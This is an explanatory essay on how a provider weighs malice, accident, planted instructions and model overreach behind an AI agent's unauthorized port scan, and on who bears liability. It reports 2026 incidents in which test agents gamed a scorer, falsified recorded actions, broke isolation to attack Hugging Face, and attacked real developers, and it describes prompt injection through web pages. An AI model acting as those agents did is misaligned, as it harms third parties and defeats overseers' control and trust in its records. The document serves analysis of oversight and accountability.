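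A provider that considered only malice and accident would put the chance of malice at 83%, because it would compare five malicious scans with one accidental scan. In Wald's test, the scan would have a likelihood ratio of 5,000 and add 8.5 to the user's tally, enough by itself to cross the earlier threshold of 6.8. If the provider also considers planted instructions and overreach, the ratio falls to 500 and the scan adds 6.2, just below the threshold.

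The answer also depends on who the user is. Security testers' agents routinely scan clients' servers, so a mistyped address is a much more likely cause of an unauthorized scan. If a tester has a 1% chance of causing one by accident, 88% of unauthorized scans by testers' agents are accidental and only 4% are malicious.

If the same user's agent scans another stranger's server the next day, the probability of malice rises to 66%, assuming that the same explanation holds on both days and the scans are otherwise independent. Repeated scans by one user's agent therefore strengthen the case against that user, whereas scans by the agents of many unrelated users weaken the case against each of them.

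### When the model is the suspect

Suppose the provider handles 10,000 of these tasks a day and normally sees 15 scans. The day after it releases an updated model, it sees 60, in unconnected accounts. The users are unlikely to have all turned malicious overnight. If causes other than the model's overreach, including malice, still produce ten scans, overreach now accounts for 50 of the 60, or 83%, and malice for 8%. A user whose agent scans a server that day deserves about a quarter of the suspicion that the same act would have justified the day before.

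The provider should first rule out other causes that could affect many accounts at once, such as a new release of popular agent software or instructions planted on a busy website. It can compare customers on the new model with those still on the old one. If scans rose equally in both groups, the model update is probably not the cause. If they rose only among agents that had read a particular page, the page is the more likely cause.

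Evidence against a model applies to every copy because all copies have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A model that tends to overreach in one customer's account will tend to do so in another's under the same conditions. The provider can therefore add up incidents from thousands of accounts, even if each account has had only one. The software company's 200 users have no such common cause behind their behavior, so learning that one of them wanted to attack a server provides almost no evidence about the other 199.

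A tally against a model is also hard to escape by opening new accounts, because they all use the same model. But banning the accounts where it misbehaved would help little, since the next customer's agent would behave the same way. The provider has to retrain the model, return to the previous version or limit what its agents can do, for example by blocking scans of servers that are not on an approved list. A narrow limit is better because any limit also restricts honest customers.

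Copies of a model run with different instructions, tools and safeguards, so a tendency may appear in only some settings. Misconduct in a test without safeguards is weaker evidence about a product that has them. Suspicion can also extend beyond one model. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to ask whether misbehaviour comes from particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. If it does, other models with the same training deserve a closer look even if they haven't misbehaved.

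### Two tests that went wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and some of those agents looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports these findings. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and they spent six days at OpenAI examining its records.

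KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company. For days after Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, even OpenAI, which was running the agents, didn't know that its own testing was responsible.

The agents had invented their own names, and two with the same task had almost the same name, so the investigators traced messages back to transcripts of each agent's reasoning and actions. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their roughly 1,300 transcripts had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

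Even these records were imperfect. Most of the transcripts lacked small pieces, and in about 7% the agents had falsified some of their recorded actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

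About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares don't show which model was more likely to take part unless we also know how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched. If the research model also ran 95% of all the agents, the two models were equally likely to take part.

More than 90% of the 533 agents that used the message board during the main attack quickly joined in, which suggests the problem was not confined to a few bad agents. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so an innocent accident is unlikely. When nearly every copy does the same thing in the same circumstances, it is more useful to suspect the model and the circumstances than any single copy.

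Agents also received instructions from other agents. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted the work, though nobody tested this. Obeying a message from an unfamiliar agent is somewhat like obeying instructions planted in a web page, but here the sender was another of OpenAI's own agents.

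California could easily decide whom to sue because OpenAI had built the models, set the tasks and run the agents. In August, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

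California's complaint against OpenAI alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the remedies sought include court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

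If that number is right, it strengthens the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because each earlier incident should have raised OpenAI's estimate of how often its models overreach. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A problem that every lab knows about is easier to foresee, though the complaint about the choice of defendant may be fair. The reported claims concern OpenAI's own safeguards and public statements, so the court may not have to decide whether an agent's acts count as its owner's.

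The second incident happened later that month at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's statement that it ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

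iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that one agent submitted malicious code to a real developer, who refused it, and that the institute found no resulting harm.

An agent could also carry out a small Sybil attack that its user did not want, for example by opening several accounts to pressure a developer who had refused its code. A person who hides the connection between several accounts is usually being dishonest, but if an agent opened the accounts, its user may not know they exist. The website should still combine the accounts' flags into one tally, because the accounts have one source, but it should be slower to conclude that the user is dishonest.

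The test is useful evidence about the model because the institute gave every model the same user and task, so differences in behaviour are more likely to come from the models. The count of 17 is weaker evidence if Mythos 5 had most of the runs.

The institute had run the exercise with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In response to the incident, the institute planned real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, which address its own part in what happened.

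In four other incidents, more of the blame seems to lie with the evaluation partner that built all four tests. Anthropic says that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe. A search like this helps a developer estimate how often a model misbehaves, although here both the reviewer and the model under suspicion were versions of Claude.

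### When the user is a victim

Planted instructions work because an agent reads text from strangers as part of its job and may mistake some of it for orders. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to scan a particular server. An agent that follows it runs the scan under its user's name, though the user never sees the instruction. The user is then a victim who appears guilty, like the owner of a stolen API key.

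The provider can check this explanation by searching what the agents read before the scan for an instruction to scan that server. Suppose such searches find an instruction in 90% of cases involving planted instructions and 0.1% of other cases. Finding one would then raise the probability of planted instructions from 27% to more than 99%.

But a malicious user could write the page and send the agent to it as an alibi. If one in ten malicious users does this, the probability falls to 88%, and the user is the culprit in most of the remaining cases. The provider can check whether the user's prompt led the agent straight to the page, and whether the same text has affected agents in unrelated accounts. Both checks require records of what the agents read as well as what they did.

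Whoever planted the text deserves the suspicion, but the provider will seldom know who that is. It can instead keep a tally against the page's address or the text itself, and stop every customer's agents from following the text. But the attacker can easily reword the text or move it to a new address, so this tally has the same weakness as one kept against an IP address.

The provider should still pause an agent that has followed planted instructions, because the danger is the same whoever is to blame. The instructions may also remain in the agent's memory and in any fork of the agent. Once the user has removed them, the provider can restore access without leaving a flag against the user. If a company's agents keep following planted instructions, the provider could reasonably require the company to restrict the agents' tools. The provider should record that restriction as a response to carelessness,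 separately from any suspicion of an attack.

OpenAI can warn a customer about an agent's conduct without accusing the user. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, an alert can describe a "potentially unintended" data transfer, data access or destructive activity, with a fourth category for anything else. The alert identifies the model and the request, and records whether OpenAI registered a block, though a registered block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped.

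The alert does not identify the user, so the software company in the running example would have to match the request with its own logs, then ask the user what the agent was supposed to do. Until then, "unintended" is only OpenAI's guess, since the user may have wanted exactly what happened. The alerts could also help OpenAI detect a faulty model. Each alert names the model, so OpenAI could count alerts by version and notice a jump after an update.

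### Who should be liable?

A tally should reflect the evidence about who caused the scan. Liability can reasonably fall on someone else, since the law sometimes makes people pay for harm without proof of fault, often because they were best placed to prevent it.

The user is the obvious candidate under agency law. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a principal is bound by what an agent does with actual authority, which may be express or implied. The principal can also be bound through ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct reasonably lead an outsider to believe that the agent has permission. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) says that implied authority covers what an agent reasonably understands to be necessary for its task. A user's request to test a client's network would normally cover scanning that network, but not a stranger's server.

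A human agent who exceeded the user's instructions could be personally liable, but software cannot be, so a third party it harms might have no one to claim from. The best argument for holding the user liable anyway is that the user chose the task, knew its purpose and stood to benefit. If users could escape liability by blaming the agent, attackers would do so.

*Acting with AI* (2026) argues against making the user automatically liable. Employers are generally liable for their employees' wrongs because they control how the work is done. A customer who hires an independent contractor specifies only the result, and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Someone who tells an agent to "check my client's security" is more like the contractor's customer. If the agent then chooses a harmful method, *Acting with AI* would place liability on the developer or deployer that gave it such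 unrestricted abilities.

In a law review article, Kolt (2026) gives another reason for caution. People usually control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which may not work well on software that makes decisions quickly, at large scale and in ways people can't interpret. A user who starts one agent can hardly supervise eight subagents while they work.

In the running example, the software company is the deployer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to treat an AI system as its deployer's instrument. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and proposes that anyone who deploys a model be liable for its actions as if they had taken them themselves. Under that proposal, where the law requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it, even if no human did.

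This rule is attractive because it gives one party a strong reason to prevent harm and doesn't reward procedures that merely make that party look blameless. The software company decides which tools and servers its agents can reach, keeps their logs and knows its users. The stranger would also know whom to sue and would not have to prove which of the four explanations was true.

But the company cannot inspect the provider's model or test every update in advance. On the day when scans rose from 15 to 60, deployers would be held responsible mostly for the provider's mistake. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would address this by letting a deployer seek dismissal from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A deployer could still be liable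 for misusing the system or modifying it without authorisation.

The case for making the developer liable is strongest when the model is at fault, because only the developer can retrain the model, and one correction protects every customer. A developer that provides the model directly can also see a pattern across accounts, even if each deployer sees only one incident. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

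Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the wider bill, defended it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) by pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that another draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

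A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault. It would also void contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability. Otherwise, a developer could write its terms so that the software company paid for the developer's mistakes.

Whether the scan was "unintended" depends on whose intention counts. If the user wanted the scan, the model did what it was told, and holding the developer responsible would excuse the user. If the model went beyond its instructions, nobody intended the scan. Planted instructions are harder to classify, because an outsider intended the scan but the user and the developer did not. The developer could have made the model more resistant to such text, and the deployer could have limited which servers the agent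 could reach, so there is a case for sharing responsibility.

Existing proposals allow for that. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes work by the legal scholar Anat Lior, who accepts that an agent can have several jointly liable principals and would assign hackers a major share of the liability for a security breach. Lior told Axios that AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Joint liability would help the stranger because hackers are hard to find, while the developer and deployer can usually be found and can pay damages.

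The stranger would still need evidence, and the provider and the software company hold most of it. Lior argues that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A port scan is less conclusive because all four explanations produce the same traffic.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, offers another solution. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, it makes producers of software and AI systems strictly liable for defects. If a claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes a defect. A provider that refused to hand over the subagent's records could therefore lose the case. But the stranger would have no claim under this rule if the scan damaged nothing.
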